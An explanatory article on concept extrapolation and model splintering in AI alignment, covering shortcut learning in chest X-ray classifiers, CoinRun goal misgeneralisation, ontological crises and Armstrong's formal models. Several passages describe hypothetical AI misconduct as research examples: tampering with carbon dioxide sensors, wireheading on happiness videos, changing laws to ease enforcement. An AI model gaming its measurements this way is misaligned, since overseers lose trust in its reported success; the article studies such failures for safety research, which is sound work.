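# Concept extrapolation: extending a learned concept to situations where it becomes ambiguous

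## What it means for a learned concept to become ambiguous

Concept extrapolation is the task of taking a concept, feature or goal that a system learned in one setting and extending it to a wider setting where the old definition no longer settles every case. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, built a research programme around this task with his colleagues. The task is difficult because machine-learning systems learn concepts such as "tumour" or "a job well done" from examples rather than from full definitions. In any finite set of examples, some features always occur together that can occur separately elsewhere. When they occur separately, the examples no longer determine which of them the concept was about.

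Medical imaging provides a standard example. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is clearly visible on an X-ray. A hospital's archive therefore contains many X-rays that show both a collapsed lung and a tube, and a program trained on the archive to detect collapsed lungs may learn, wholly or partly, to detect tubes.

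The program is a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes. Each training image has a label, the answer the classifier should give. Features are properties of an image that could help with the answer, such as the edge of a shrunken lung or the outline of a tube. The training distribution is the mix of cases that the training examples come from, and an input unlike anything in that mix is out-of-distribution. The designers' intended concept is "collapsed lung". "Chest drain" is a proxy, a different concept that matches the intended one on all or nearly all of the training data.

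### How far the classifier had learned the wrong thing

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied an existing neural network on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that the collapsed lungs it missed very often had no drain. The team then sorted the collapsed lung cases in the test set by whether a drain was present, and found that 80% had one.

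The network's AUC was 0.94 on collapsed lungs with drains and 0.77 on those without. AUC is the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is a coin toss). The respectable overall figure of 0.87 hid this gap. The network did worse on the cases where detection matters most, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a drained one is usually under control.

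The classifier had learned something about lungs, though it also relied on chest drains. It scored 0.77 on the cases without drains, where a pure drain detector would score about 0.5 at best because it would have no basis for ranking an undrained collapsed lung above a healthy one. Retellings tend to overstate the reliance on drains. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer on the subject, says the classifier "was acting as a chest drain detector" and calls it useless. The reliance itself is well documented. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) treats the drain as a typical shortcut for this diagnosis and cites the same pattern in a second large collection of X-rays.

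A learner can rely on a proxy even when its training data contains examples that could rule the proxy out. A spurious correlation is complete when there are no such examples, because the proxy matches the intended concept throughout the labelled data. For instance, a learner can't tell from X-rays of collapsed lungs with drains and healthy lungs without them whether the label tracks the lung or the drain. It would need X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains or healthy lungs with them. In symbols, if *f* is the intended concept and *g* the proxy, a complete spurious correlation means that *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every labelled example *x*. Any training procedure that scores a classifier only on its agreement with the labels must then give *f* and *g* the same score.

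The correlation in the hospital data was incomplete. One in five pneumothorax cases in the test set had no drain, and unless the training images were very different, the training labels contained evidence against the proxy that the network used only partly. Researchers now deliberately build training sets with both incomplete and complete correlations. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases contain a drain. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), every pneumothorax case in the training data has one, which makes the correlation complete if no negative case does. The complete version is harder because using the same labels more carefully will not help.

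Inductive bias determines which concept the classifier learns. It is the tendency of a learning method to favor some solutions, usually simpler ones, over others that fit equally well. Franklin and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has to tell wolves photographed on snow from foxes photographed on grass. The easiest way to do this is to tell white from green, but a classifier that does so will misclassify a fox photographed on snow.

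### Splintering and extrapolation

In this programme, model splintering means that a change in the world, or in the model of it, has separated features that a concept had treated as one. The primer's main example is death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and went along with everything else that mattered, namely permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient out of bed the next day. A police AI using the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons for multiple killings. Medicine and law switched to brain death, and a technology for repairing brains would force another change of definition.

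New knowledge can also make a concept ambiguous, even if the world hasn't changed as it did in that example. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Armstrong points to energy. Physicists had a concept of energy before relativity and still have one after it, and the two are clearly continuous but not identical. A concept can also become ambiguous because the system itself grows more powerful. Franklin and colleagues imagine an AI whose task is to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as measured by a network of sensors. As long as the AI can't tamper with the sensors, low readings go with low carbon dioxide. Once it can, it can lower the readings without reducing carbon dioxide.

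Concept extrapolation is the response to splintering. The primer defines it as carrying a concept over into the changed environment while losing as little of the old meaning as possible. This works as a statement of the aim but not as a test, because someone must already know which part of the old concept carried the meaning. Armstrong concedes in the interview that judging whether a concept has been extended well depends on human values, which also need extending.

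Value extrapolation is the programme's term for concept extrapolation when the concept is a goal, a preference or a reward function (the rule that scores how well a system is doing, and that training pushes the system to maximise). The stakes are higher here because an agent with a splintered goal may skilfully pursue the wrong thing, while a classifier with a splintered concept mislabels a picture. Armstrong worries that as a system becomes more capable, largely by improving its model of the world, a goal defined in terms of the old, cruder model will go badly wrong if it stays the same.

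The task has two stages, which Armstrong calls diversifying and disambiguating, terms taken from the machine-learning literature. Diversifying means producing several candidate extrapolations, versions of the concept that all fit the training data but disagree on new cases. Disambiguating means choosing among them. For the X-rays, this would mean producing both a collapsed-lung detector and a chest-drain detector, then asking the designers which one they wanted. Unlabelled data, meaning examples from the new setting without answers, can help with diversifying. For example, a set of undiagnosed X-rays, some with tubes beside apparently healthy lungs, is enough to suggest that tubes and collapsed lungs are separate things, but not to show which of them the label refers to.

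Armstrong emphasizes diversifying most. He tells Filan that one of the larger difficulties is getting the right extrapolation onto the list of candidates, though many people think the programme is about choosing from that list. Most machine-learning methods produce only one candidate, and if that candidate is the drain detector, the right extrapolation isn't there to be chosen.

### A coin and a video

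Two examples recur in the literature on this problem, and both concern goals. The first is CoinRun, a simple platform game in the style of Super Mario with automatically generated levels. The agent earns its reward by reaching a coin, which during training always lies at the far right end of the level. The agent therefore earns the same reward on every training level whether its goal is to reach the coin or to reach the right-hand end. This is a complete spurious correlation, with a reward function in place of a label.

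If the designers move the coin, agents trained in the ordinary way tend to run past it to the right. This is called goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skill in the new setting but uses it to pursue a proxy for the intended goal. Such an agent has learned a policy, a way of choosing its next move, and may contain no explicit representation of a reward. Its behaviour merely fits one reward better than the other. This makes the problem harder to fix, because a method that produces rival rewards needs rewards to work with. Armstrong's group wants a system that derives both rewards from the training levels and then either finds out which one its designers meant or satisfies both by collecting the coin on the way to the right-hand end.

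The other example is a thought experiment. Suppose an AI learns its goal from videos of happy people, which earn a high reward, and perhaps videos of sad people, which earn a low one. Its designers want it to make people happy, but the goal "produce videos of happy people" fits the same data. A very powerful system with that goal might fill the universe with videos and have no need for the people. Alignment researchers call this kind of failure wireheading, in which a system takes control of the measurement of its success and neglects what it was supposed to measure.

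Designing one CoinRun level with the coin on the left could break the correlation there, but more filming can't break it in the happiness case, because every example reaches the AI as a video. Armstrong accepts this and says that the wireheading explanation will always fit the training data best.

He is hopeful for a different reason. An AI with a decent model of the world would know that there are people behind the videos, whose reactions and hormones vary with their moods, and "those people are happy" is a fairly simple hypothesis for it to form. That hypothesis would rank below wireheading but far above the idea that the reward tracks stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. The intended goal should therefore appear near the top of any reasonable list of candidates, and he thinks most of the problem is solved once it is there. He calls this a strong belief but says he has not proven it. Much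 of the programme's promise for advanced AI depends on whether he is right.

### From repainted cars to honour

Splintering comes in degrees. Armstrong's example of a mild case is a car in a colour the system has never seen, which is out-of-distribution only in a trivial sense and has one obvious extrapolation. At the other extreme, the basic categories in which a system describes the world change, and it may be quite unclear what to do. Armstrong treats these cases as a continuum and wants one framework for all of them.

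Splintered concepts also differ in how many successors they have. Energy has essentially one, while temperature has at least two. Temperature once meant only what people express by saying "It feels hot today." It has since split into the physicist's temperature, which is the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and the sensation that psychologists and neuroscientists study. A metal railing and a wooden bench on the same winter morning have the same physical temperature, but only the railing hurts to touch. The ancient elements have almost no successors. Armstrong sees no real continuation of the Greek theory of air and fire in modern physics, although the theory's prediction that a rock thrown into a pond will sink still holds.

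A concept can split into many parts, as honour does. At various times people have used the word for personal integrity, magnanimity, reputation, fame, the privileges of high birth and, for women especially, chastity. In some societies these went together closely enough that honour looked like one clear thing. To a modern reader they are a loose collection of different things, so someone who promises to "act with honour" has to say which one they mean. An AI trained only on data from one such society would have had no reason to treat honour as more than one thing.

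### Two kinds of ambiguity

These cases differ in whether people already know which candidate they want. Sometimes they do, and the data failed to convey it. The radiologist wants collapsed lungs, the game's designer wants the coin, and whoever made the happiness videos wants happy people. Only the machine's concept is ambiguous, and asking the right person one well-chosen question would resolve it. Temperature mostly belongs in this group too. Although it has two candidates, a physicist and someone choosing a coat each know which one they need.

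In other cases people themselves have no settled answer. Armstrong's example is human rights, a concept that has spread fairly easily across the modern world because the line between human and non-human is mostly sharp. People disagree fiercely about embryos and fetuses, where the line blurs. The concept would also be harder to apply if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, and there are no written rules for how to apply it to them. A person asked about a case like this will either guess or give a firm answer that the next person firmly rejects. A system that records the first answer as the truth therefore adopts one side of a dispute without detecting that people disagree.

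Armstrong suggests handling such cases by acting in ways that are acceptable under every serious candidate. Most people, he says, have no defined answer to how many human lives the Mona Lisa is worth. But nearly all the answers they might arrive at rule out both a world without art and a world without living people, so we can avoid those outcomes without settling the exchange rate.

The boundary between the two kinds moves, and people can be confident yet wrong by their successors' standards. Armstrong offers the American declaration that "all men are created equal" as a successful extrapolation, because it led fairly directly to votes for women. He grants that this seems to contradict what its authors wrote and intended. If asked in 1776 whether it meant women should vote, they would presumably have said no without hesitation.

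### Where the programme came from

Armstrong introduced model splintering in a long online post in 2020, arguing that nearly every proposed alignment method runs into it. He was then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, where he spent a decade, according to EnSpire Oxford's *Dr Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of Aligned AI*. He left to found Aligned AI with Rebecca Gorman, who became its chief executive. The profile gives 2022 as the founding year, but the British company register lists its incorporation date as 13 December 2021 (Companies House, *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)*).

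The founders made large claims. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, a question-and-answer session from March 2022, Armstrong gave the company's position that solving value extrapolation is "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". He explained his reasons at more length in *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, where one reader complained in a comment that the post promised an exciting development without explaining it. The 2023 primer explains the concepts more clearly but reports no experiments of its own. Fortune (2023) reported Gorman's claim that the company's algorithm, ACE, was much better than existing methods at avoiding false connections like the drain-and-lung one. The company also sold products for language models, including EquitAI, which promotional text in Silicon Canals' *Aligned AI’s breakthrough enables AI systems to “think” in human-like concepts* describes as a way to keep gender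 bias out of their output.

It is unclear what the company is doing in 2026. The company register lists it as active, but its latest confirmation statement there dates from March 2024. Matija Franklin, the primer's lead author, and Armstrong seem to have at least partly turned to neighbouring subjects. Franklin was at University College London in December 2025 and co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which is about aligning AI systems and institutions together. Shallow Review, an undated survey table of AI safety research, lists Armstrong among those working on alignment during pretraining, the first and longest stage in training a language model.

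## How to tell that a concept has come apart

A system must detect that a concept has splintered before it can respond sensibly, and it can't do so from the old definition alone. For example, a chest-drain detector returns a score for every X-ray, but the score doesn't show whether drains still occur with collapsed lungs. The system needs a way to compare its old description of the world with its new one and determine whether the concept still refers to a single thing.

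### Ontological crises

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines an extreme version of this problem. An agent's ontology is the set of objects and states it uses to describe its surroundings. If the agent replaces its ontology, a goal stated in terms of the old one may no longer have a definite meaning, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. Atoms aren't fundamental in quantum physics, and a quantum ontology may not include them. An agent that switches to an ontology without atoms has nothing from which to calculate the temperature.

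The agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its own sensory inputs, because those stay the same whatever it comes to believe. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, has such a goal and always tries to maximise the values on its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because such an agent might resort to wireheading.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. Suppose a utility function *U* scores every state in the old ontology. He builds a map φ from new states to old ones, so the agent can score a new state *s* as *U*(φ(*s*)). The map can be uncertain, in which case it assigns probabilities to several old states, and the new state's score is the average of their scores weighted by those probabilities.

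De Blanc chooses φ by looking only at how the states behave, not at their names. He pairs φ with a second map from old to new, and he wants each model to be able to simulate the other. If you translate a new state into the old ontology, predict there what an action will do, and translate the prediction back, the result should match the new model's direct prediction. The two models should also predict the same observations for the agent. A program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can, using Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

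De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes its corridor has four cells. The agent can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten runs of the program matched the right end of the five-cell corridor with the right end of the four-cell one, so the agent should still walk to the right end, as most people would say.

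De Blanc's map matched the middle cell of the long corridor with the old second cell with probability 0.503 and with the old third cell with probability 0.496. Suppose the goal had been to stand in the second cell. In a corridor of four cells, the second from the left is also the third from the right. In a corridor of five these are different cells, so the goal has splintered. The map would give the second cell from the left a score of 1 and the middle cell 0.503, so the agent would go to the second from the left. The nearly even split over the middle cell is a sign of the ambiguity, but the method doesn't include a check for such signs.

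De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, restricts it to models with a finite number of states, and says the calculation becomes unmanageable for large ones. He wanted to get other people to work on the problem.

### Models, refinements and rewards

Armstrong's formalism also maps new situations back to old ones, but the map doesn't have to cover every new situation. A goal can become ambiguous in the situations left out, and the formalism can be used to check whether it has.

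In this formalism a model is a triple, *M* = {*F*, *E*, *Q*}:

- *F* is a set of features, such as the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas.
- *E* is a set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model is at least roughly valid.
- *Q* is a probability distribution, which gives the chance of some facts given others. For a gas under ordinary conditions, *Q* could be the ideal gas law, which fixes the temperature once you know the other three features.

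Armstrong wants to compare one imperfect model with the next, so the triple isn't meant to describe ultimate reality. He thinks that methods built around an ideal model miss the transition between models. AIXI, for instance, assigns weight to every program that could have produced its observations and adjusts the weights as new observations arrive. The move from classical to quantum physics is just another adjustment, and the algorithm doesn't mark it as unusual.

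A second model *M*′ = {*F*′, *E*′, *Q*′} refines *M* if it covers everything that *M* covered and does at least as well by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. It covers *M* if there is a map *q* that takes some of the new environments back to old ones and reaches every old environment. For example, the van der Waals equations refine the ideal gas law by adding a feature for the volume that a fixed number of molecules occupies, which differs from gas to gas. The old model's "litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" becomes a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on, and *q* maps all of these back to "litre of gas" by dropping the extra feature. To check that the new model predicts at least as well, you translate the old question into new terms and compare *Q*(*E*₁ | *E*₂) with *Q*′(*q*⁻¹(*E*₁) | *q*⁻¹(*E*₂)), where *q*⁻¹ collects all the new counterparts of an old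 set of environments.

If *R* is a reward function on the old model, a refactoring of *R* is a reward function *R*′ on the new model that gives the same reward wherever *q* applies, so that *R*′(*e*) = *R*(*q*(*e*)). Elsewhere, *R*′ can give any reward. A natural refactoring is one that can be stated simply in terms of the new features, and Armstrong allows it to match the old rewards only approximately. The refinement splinters *R* if two natural refactorings disagree by more than a small amount.

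More technically, Armstrong counts a reward as splintered whenever it lacks a unique natural refactoring. This definition also covers concepts with no natural successor, such as the Greek element of fire, which arguably has none in modern physics. The same test works for ordinary concepts if you treat "has this feature" as a reward of 1 or 0 and ask whether that reward splinters.

### Rubes and bleggs

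Armstrong illustrates the test with two kinds of object borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that stay dark at night. Bleggs are blue, furred eggs that glow. Suppose a factory trains a sorting robot on 40 rubes and 60 bleggs and rewards it according to the number of rubes. "Count the red objects", "count the smooth objects" and "count the cubes" all give 40.

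Any weighted sum of these counts also fits the training set if the weights add up to 1, even if some are negative. One of Armstrong's examples adds the number of cubes, half the number of smooth objects and half the number of dark objects, then subtracts the number of red objects. On the training set that is 40 + 20 + 20 − 40 = 40. A robot could learn this rule, which penalises redness, and get a perfect score.

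The rule is safer than it looks while the old correlations hold. If the robot can see only that an object is red, its *Q* still predicts that the object is a smooth, dark cube, so the rule gives 1 + ½ + ½ − 1 = 1, the right answer for a rube.

A reward does not splinter just because a robot notices more features. A robot that at first tracks only colour and texture may later track shape too, and it can then describe blue cubes. If it gives blue cubes a probability of zero, all the candidate rewards still agree on every object it expects to meet. The reward starts to splinter when mixed objects appear. The table shows the counts after five red, furred cubes arrive, and then after five blue, smooth cubes join them.

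| Objects | Count red | Count smooth | Count cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 rubes and 60 bleggs | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| The same, plus 5 red furred cubes | 45 | 40 | 45 |
| The same, plus 5 blue smooth cubes | 45 | 45 | 50 |

After the first delivery, "count red" and "count smooth" give different totals, but "count red" and "count cubes" still agree. The robot has learned that texture can vary independently of colour, but has no evidence yet that shape can. Whether a reward has splintered therefore depends on the range of environments considered, and a reward that is intact in one factory may have splintered in another.

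In the last row, "count red" and "count smooth" both give 45 again, although they count ten objects differently. This is why the robot has to compare candidates across many environments and can't rely on one total.

### Why the original training data matters

A system that revises its model many times could check for splintering by comparing each new model with the previous one. Armstrong shows that this check can miss an ambiguity, because a series of natural refactorings is not always a natural refactoring overall.

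Suppose the robot at first sees only colour. It learns "count red" from the training set, where all red things are cubes. Then it moves to a larger warehouse that also contains ten red eggs. Since colour is the only feature it can see, "count red" extends to the warehouse in just one way, and the robot counts the eggs. Later it gets a better camera and can see shape as well. Its existing rule for the warehouse, "count red", still makes sense when shape is added. The robot therefore had only one candidate rule at each step.

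If the robot goes back to the training set with the better camera, it finds two rules that fit the rewards. The 40 rewarded objects were all red cubes, so "count red" and "count cubes" fit equally well, but they disagree about all ten eggs. The robot had chosen colour only because it learned about colour first. Armstrong concludes that an AI should use its model of the training environment to look for splintering directly.

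This also works for features that nobody noticed during training. In Yudkowsky's story, rubes contain palladium and bleggs contain vanadium. Suppose the robot learns to detect metals only after training and finds many rubes in the warehouse with vanadium inside. If it checks the training objects for metals, it can discover that every rewarded object contained palladium, so palladium is another candidate for what the reward was about. The designers must therefore keep the training examples, or a detailed record of them, in a form the robot can re-examine.

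The same check might detect wireheading. Armstrong suggests that the robot could represent each property twice, once as a property of the object and once as a reading on its own detector. In training the two always match. If the robot can foresee situations in which they differ, "maximise rubes" and "maximise rube readings" become separate candidates for its goal, and it can ask which one its designers meant.

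### When the disagreement starts to matter

Two candidates can differ in meaning long before the difference affects what a system should do. *Reward splintering for AI design*, a later post in Armstrong's programme, distinguishes the splintering of a rewarded feature from the splintering of the reward itself. In its main example, an AI talks to people who afterwards click either "happy" or "disappointed", and the reward is 1 for a happy click. The AI later learns to recognise smiles and finds that, in its training data, they correlate almost perfectly with the reward. The rewarded feature has now splintered, because the reward might be about clicks or about smiles, but the reward itself is still intact because whatever produces more of one produces more of the other. The reward splinters once the AI meets people who smile and leave without clicking, or bored people who click at random.

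The post also proposes a way to measure this. For each candidate reward *r*, let *d*(*r*, *R*) be its distance from the real reward on the training data and *c*(*r*) its complexity. Its fit is *f*(*r*) = exp(−*d*(*r*, *R*) − *c*(*r*)), so simple candidates that match the data score highest. Let *m*(*r*) be the most that the AI could expect to earn if it pursued *r* alone. The divergence is

Σ *f*(*r*) *m*(*r*) − *m*(Σ *f*(*r*) *r*).

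The first term adds up what the AI could earn by giving each candidate its own ideal policy. The second is what it could earn with one policy that pursues a weighted mixture of the candidates. Suppose that clicks and smiles each have a fit of 0.5. One policy earns 10 clicks and 2 smiles, another earns 2 clicks and 10 smiles, and a third earns 7 of each. The first term is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. The third policy is best for the mixture and earns 7, so the divergence is 10 − 7 = 3. If some policy could earn 10 of each, the divergence would be zero. The AI concludes that there is serious splintering when the divergence passes a threshold, though the post does not explain how to set one.

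This measures conflict between goals rather than disagreement between concepts. In CoinRun with the coin moved, an agent can often collect the coin on its way to the right-hand end, so the divergence would be close to zero even though collecting the coin and reaching the end are different goals. The measure suits an AI deciding whether a choice is urgent, but a designer who wants to know what the agent has learned would still have to compare the candidates case by case.

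Conflict can also arise between two goals that a system really has. *Reward splintering for AI design* imagines an AI that works as both police officer and social worker, with rewards for enforcing the law and for making people happy. If no training case involved both goals, the AI has not learned what to do when they conflict. Armstrong's slides *“Generalised” models* give the human example of a Croatian who was both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. The Croatian did not need to rank these preferences until Yugoslavia broke up. Armstrong describes such preferences as strong but underdefined.

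More knowledge can also help. The police AI might form the concept of its programmers' approval and see that enforcing the law and making people happy are both instances of it, which would give it a way to handle conflicts between them. But an AI's growing power can still break correlations between features, as with the carbon dioxide sensors. An AI with political influence could change the law to one that is easier to enforce, and the post recommends extra caution when the AI's own policy breaks a correlation in this way.

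### New inputs and revised models

One reader of Armstrong's 2020 post objected that it conflated going out-of-distribution with splintering, which the reader saw as a change that a system makes to its own model. For example, a classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs might learn to tell them apart by colour. A white cat would put it out-of-distribution, but the classifier wouldn't revise its model. It would still take in the same grid of pixels and choose between the same two answers. Most neural networks never change their basic set of features, so on this view most of them never splinter in the strict sense.

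The formalism technically covers the white cat. Armstrong counts it as a refinement when *E* grows and *F* stays the same, and the candidates "black" and "cat-shaped" both fit the training labels but disagree about the new picture. However, the test only covers candidates that are simple to state in the system's own features. If those features are pixels, darkness is very simple and the shape of a cat is very complicated, so the system might find darkness as the only natural candidate and report no ambiguity. The reader's objection is therefore reasonable, even if the definition can be made to fit the case, because a system that never revises its features may lack the ones that would make "cat-shaped" simple to state.

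Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered. The reader answered that the two problems are prevented in different ways. To keep a system from going out-of-distribution, you might improve its surroundings or detect when they change, whereas to prevent dangerous revisions you would alter the learning system itself. Armstrong was more interested in what an agent can do once it suspects a problem, and the reader agreed that the options at that point may be much the same in both cases.

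### Grue and the blockchain

The candidates so far have been ones that a person might seriously propose, but the definition of a refactoring also allows far stranger ones. One example is "count every red object except that one", where "that one" is an ordinary rube that arrived after training. This rule matches "count red" on all 100 training objects and disagrees about the new one. Anyone can write such a rule for any new object, or for the same objects a few seconds later. Only the word "natural" excludes these rules. Without it, every reward would splinter all the time, and a test for splintering would be useless as a warning.

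The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the general point with an invented colour, grue. An object is grue if it is green and first examined before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. All emeralds examined so far are green, so they are also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two make conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

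Filan raised a version of this with Armstrong on AXRP. The Bitcoin blockchain, the shared record of all Bitcoin transactions, gets longer almost every day, so the world is nearly always in a state it has never been in before. Suppose Filan wants his bank balance to be high. We could extrapolate that he always will, or that he will want it high until the blockchain reaches a certain length and low after that. Both extrapolations fit everything he has done so far. Does this mean concepts are constantly splintering?

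Armstrong agreed that they are, and that the space of possible extrapolations is huge and growing, but he denied that the space of acceptable ones grows with it. He gave several reasons for ignoring the flip. One is simplicity, since a preference with a blockchain clause takes longer to state, though he didn't want to rely heavily on this alone. He added that other human values show no sign of such reversals, which would make a single exception more surprising. He also argued that someone who planned to want a low balance would probably have left some trace of it, such as talk of cashing out.

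He also appealed to meta-preferences, people's preferences about their own preferences. If you asked people whether they would like their values to reverse when the blockchain reaches some length, they would tend to say no. This seems to me the obvious response to the case, but supporting it takes more than observation.

Armstrong has himself argued that nobody can infer a person's values from their behaviour without further assumptions, so the answer "no" counts as evidence only if the AI already has a rule linking what people say to what they value.

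His last reply was that the candidates roughly cancel out. For every candidate under which a person suddenly stops caring about something, there is another under which they suddenly care twice as much, so a system that averages them ends up roughly where it started. He compared this to waving a mug, which might cause or prevent a tsunami in three years, so we sensibly ignore both possibilities. Filan objected that if the candidates are "I value this as before" and "I value the opposite", the average of *X* and −*X* is zero, and the system is left with no preferences.

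The average can support either Armstrong or Filan, depending on which candidates are chosen. If a person values human life at 1 today, and the candidates for tomorrow are 0 and 2, the average is 1. If they are 1 and −1, the average is 0. To cancel a complete reversal, Armstrong would need a candidate at 3 with the same weight as the reversal, and averaging doesn't determine what that weight should be. Filan suggested that Armstrong really needed a prior, a set of starting weights over possible concepts, and Armstrong replied that he would get one from simplicity and meta-preferences. Cancellation is therefore not a separate defence, because it depends on the prior. A prior that gives 99% of the weight to "no change" and 1% to reversal makes the average 0.98, which removes Filan's problem without any cancellation.

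Armstrong compared this to ordinary induction, where scientists also need a prior and manage well enough. But a scientist with a bad prior about emeralds will find out when the next emerald turns up, while an AI with a bad prior about what people will want next year won't find out unless somebody tells it.

### What "natural" leaves open

Whether a candidate is simple depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. An English speaker needs a date to define "grue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". An AI creates many of its own features, and Armstrong notes that it matters a lot whether one of them is "temperature" or "divergence from standard temperatures". The formalism doesn't determine which vocabulary is better. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* points out that *Q* records only what a model predicts,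 so two sets of equations with the same predictions count as the same model. This keeps the formalism general, but any measure of simplicity has to come from outside the formalism.

Armstrong had recast his models in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the transformations between them. Proving theorems this way requires a definition of which changes from one model to another count as legitimate transformations. The mathematician found another gap here, because Armstrong's several proposed definitions don't capture the transformations that matter. The mathematician thinks that a suitable definition exists and is certain that nobody has found it yet. Until somebody does, nobody can prove in general that a given way of updating a model is safe. Armstrong told Filan that he wasn't sure the formalism was useful except as a thinking tool.

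How much disagreement to accept is also an open question. "Count red" and "count smooth" differ over 5 of the 105 objects after the first delivery. Armstrong also considers a single furred rube among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs. Strictly, that one object would splinter the reward, but he prefers to speak of degrees of splintering. The tolerable degree depends on the stakes, since one cube in the wrong bin hardly matters but one missed collapsed lung may kill someone.

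Observation can narrow the choice of features. Armstrong describes a task in which each image shows two copies of the same digit, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit could also be used to classify the image. If the system then sees unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits are the parts that can differ. However, observation does not rule out features such as "the blockchain is shorter than a certain length", which was true in every training case and is false later, so it diverges from the other features as clearly as a digit does.

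Like "the blockchain is short", many important facts are true throughout training but can become false afterwards. Suppose an AI learns about happiness from examples of happy and sad people, all of them human. The labels can't show whether being human matters, so the AI might replace everyone with cheerful humanoid robots. Filan made the same comparison with a change that switched off everyone's consciousness. Armstrong answered that human judgment is very clear about which changes are relevant, which is true, but the AI lacks that judgment.

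Sometimes the right candidate looks as arbitrary as one of Goodman's. Another reader of the 2020 post imagined that the factory's manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The sorting robot should leave them alone, so the correct rule is "sort every rube and blegg except those two". A filter that rejects arbitrary-looking exceptions would reject this one, unless the robot knew what people use display cases for.

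Armstrong suggests scoring candidates on several criteria, including simplicity, fit with people's meta-preferences and a penalty for reversing without reason, and looking for the best overall balance. He accepts that programmers would put some of their own values into the criteria, perhaps without noticing. For example, a programmer who writes a clickbait filter may tell it that articles in the form of lists are suspect. This seemingly technical rule rests on the programmer's opinion of what is good for people to read.

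## Producing rival versions of the concept

Scoring candidates requires a list of them, but ordinary training produces only one. A neural network starts with random weights, and stochastic gradient descent adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs match the labels. Many different rules would match the labels equally well, but training ends at one of them and leaves no record of the rest.

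### Why thirty-two networks learned the same thing

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the labels and to ignore others that predict them just as well, a tendency called simplicity bias. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) measures a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in a decision boundary, the surface that separates one class from the other. One straight cut may separate white backgrounds from green ones, while a boundary between wolves and foxes has to bend many times.

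The bias helps when the intended concept is the simple one. Teney and colleagues point out that this becomes less likely as tasks grow more complex, because the data then contain more accidental patterns that are simpler than the intended concept.

Text models learn such patterns too. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a set of restaurant reviews filtered so that every positive review mentioned ambience and no negative review did. A model trained on them learned to predict a positive verdict whenever a review mentioned ambience.

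Training several networks, known as an ensemble, can fail to produce rival versions of a concept because the networks can all learn the same one. Teney and colleagues tested this on collages of four pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photo of an object. In the training collages, each picture was enough to predict the label. They trained 32 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then tested them on collages in which only one picture still matched the label. When that picture was the digit, the best network scored 99.7%. For each of the other three pictures, the best score was about 50%, which is chance, so all 32 networks had learned to use only the digit.

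Ordinary training can produce a network that mixes several features instead of relying on one. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained separate networks on a toy task with three inputs and found that each network used a roughly equal mix of all three. Such a mix is still only one candidate for the concept, and it may not match any concept a person would recognise.

### Penalising aligned gradients

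Teney and colleagues' remedy is to train many classifiers together and penalise them for using the same features. A classifier's input gradient shows how much its output would change if you nudged each input feature. Suppose there are two features, animal shape and background. A classifier that uses only shape might have the gradient (1, 0), and one that uses only background (0, 1). The dot product of two gradients, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, is 0 for this pair and 1 for two shape classifiers. Training minimises

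Σᵢ *R*(*g*ᵢ) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇*g*ᵢ(*h*ₖ) · ∇*g*ⱼ(*h*ₖ),

where *R*(*g*ᵢ) is the loss of classifier *i* on the labels, *h*ₖ is the *k*-th training example as the classifiers receive it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The labels pin every classifier to the same output at the training examples. A short distance away, the output is roughly the old value plus the step times the gradient, so classifiers with different gradients increasingly disagree as the inputs become less familiar.

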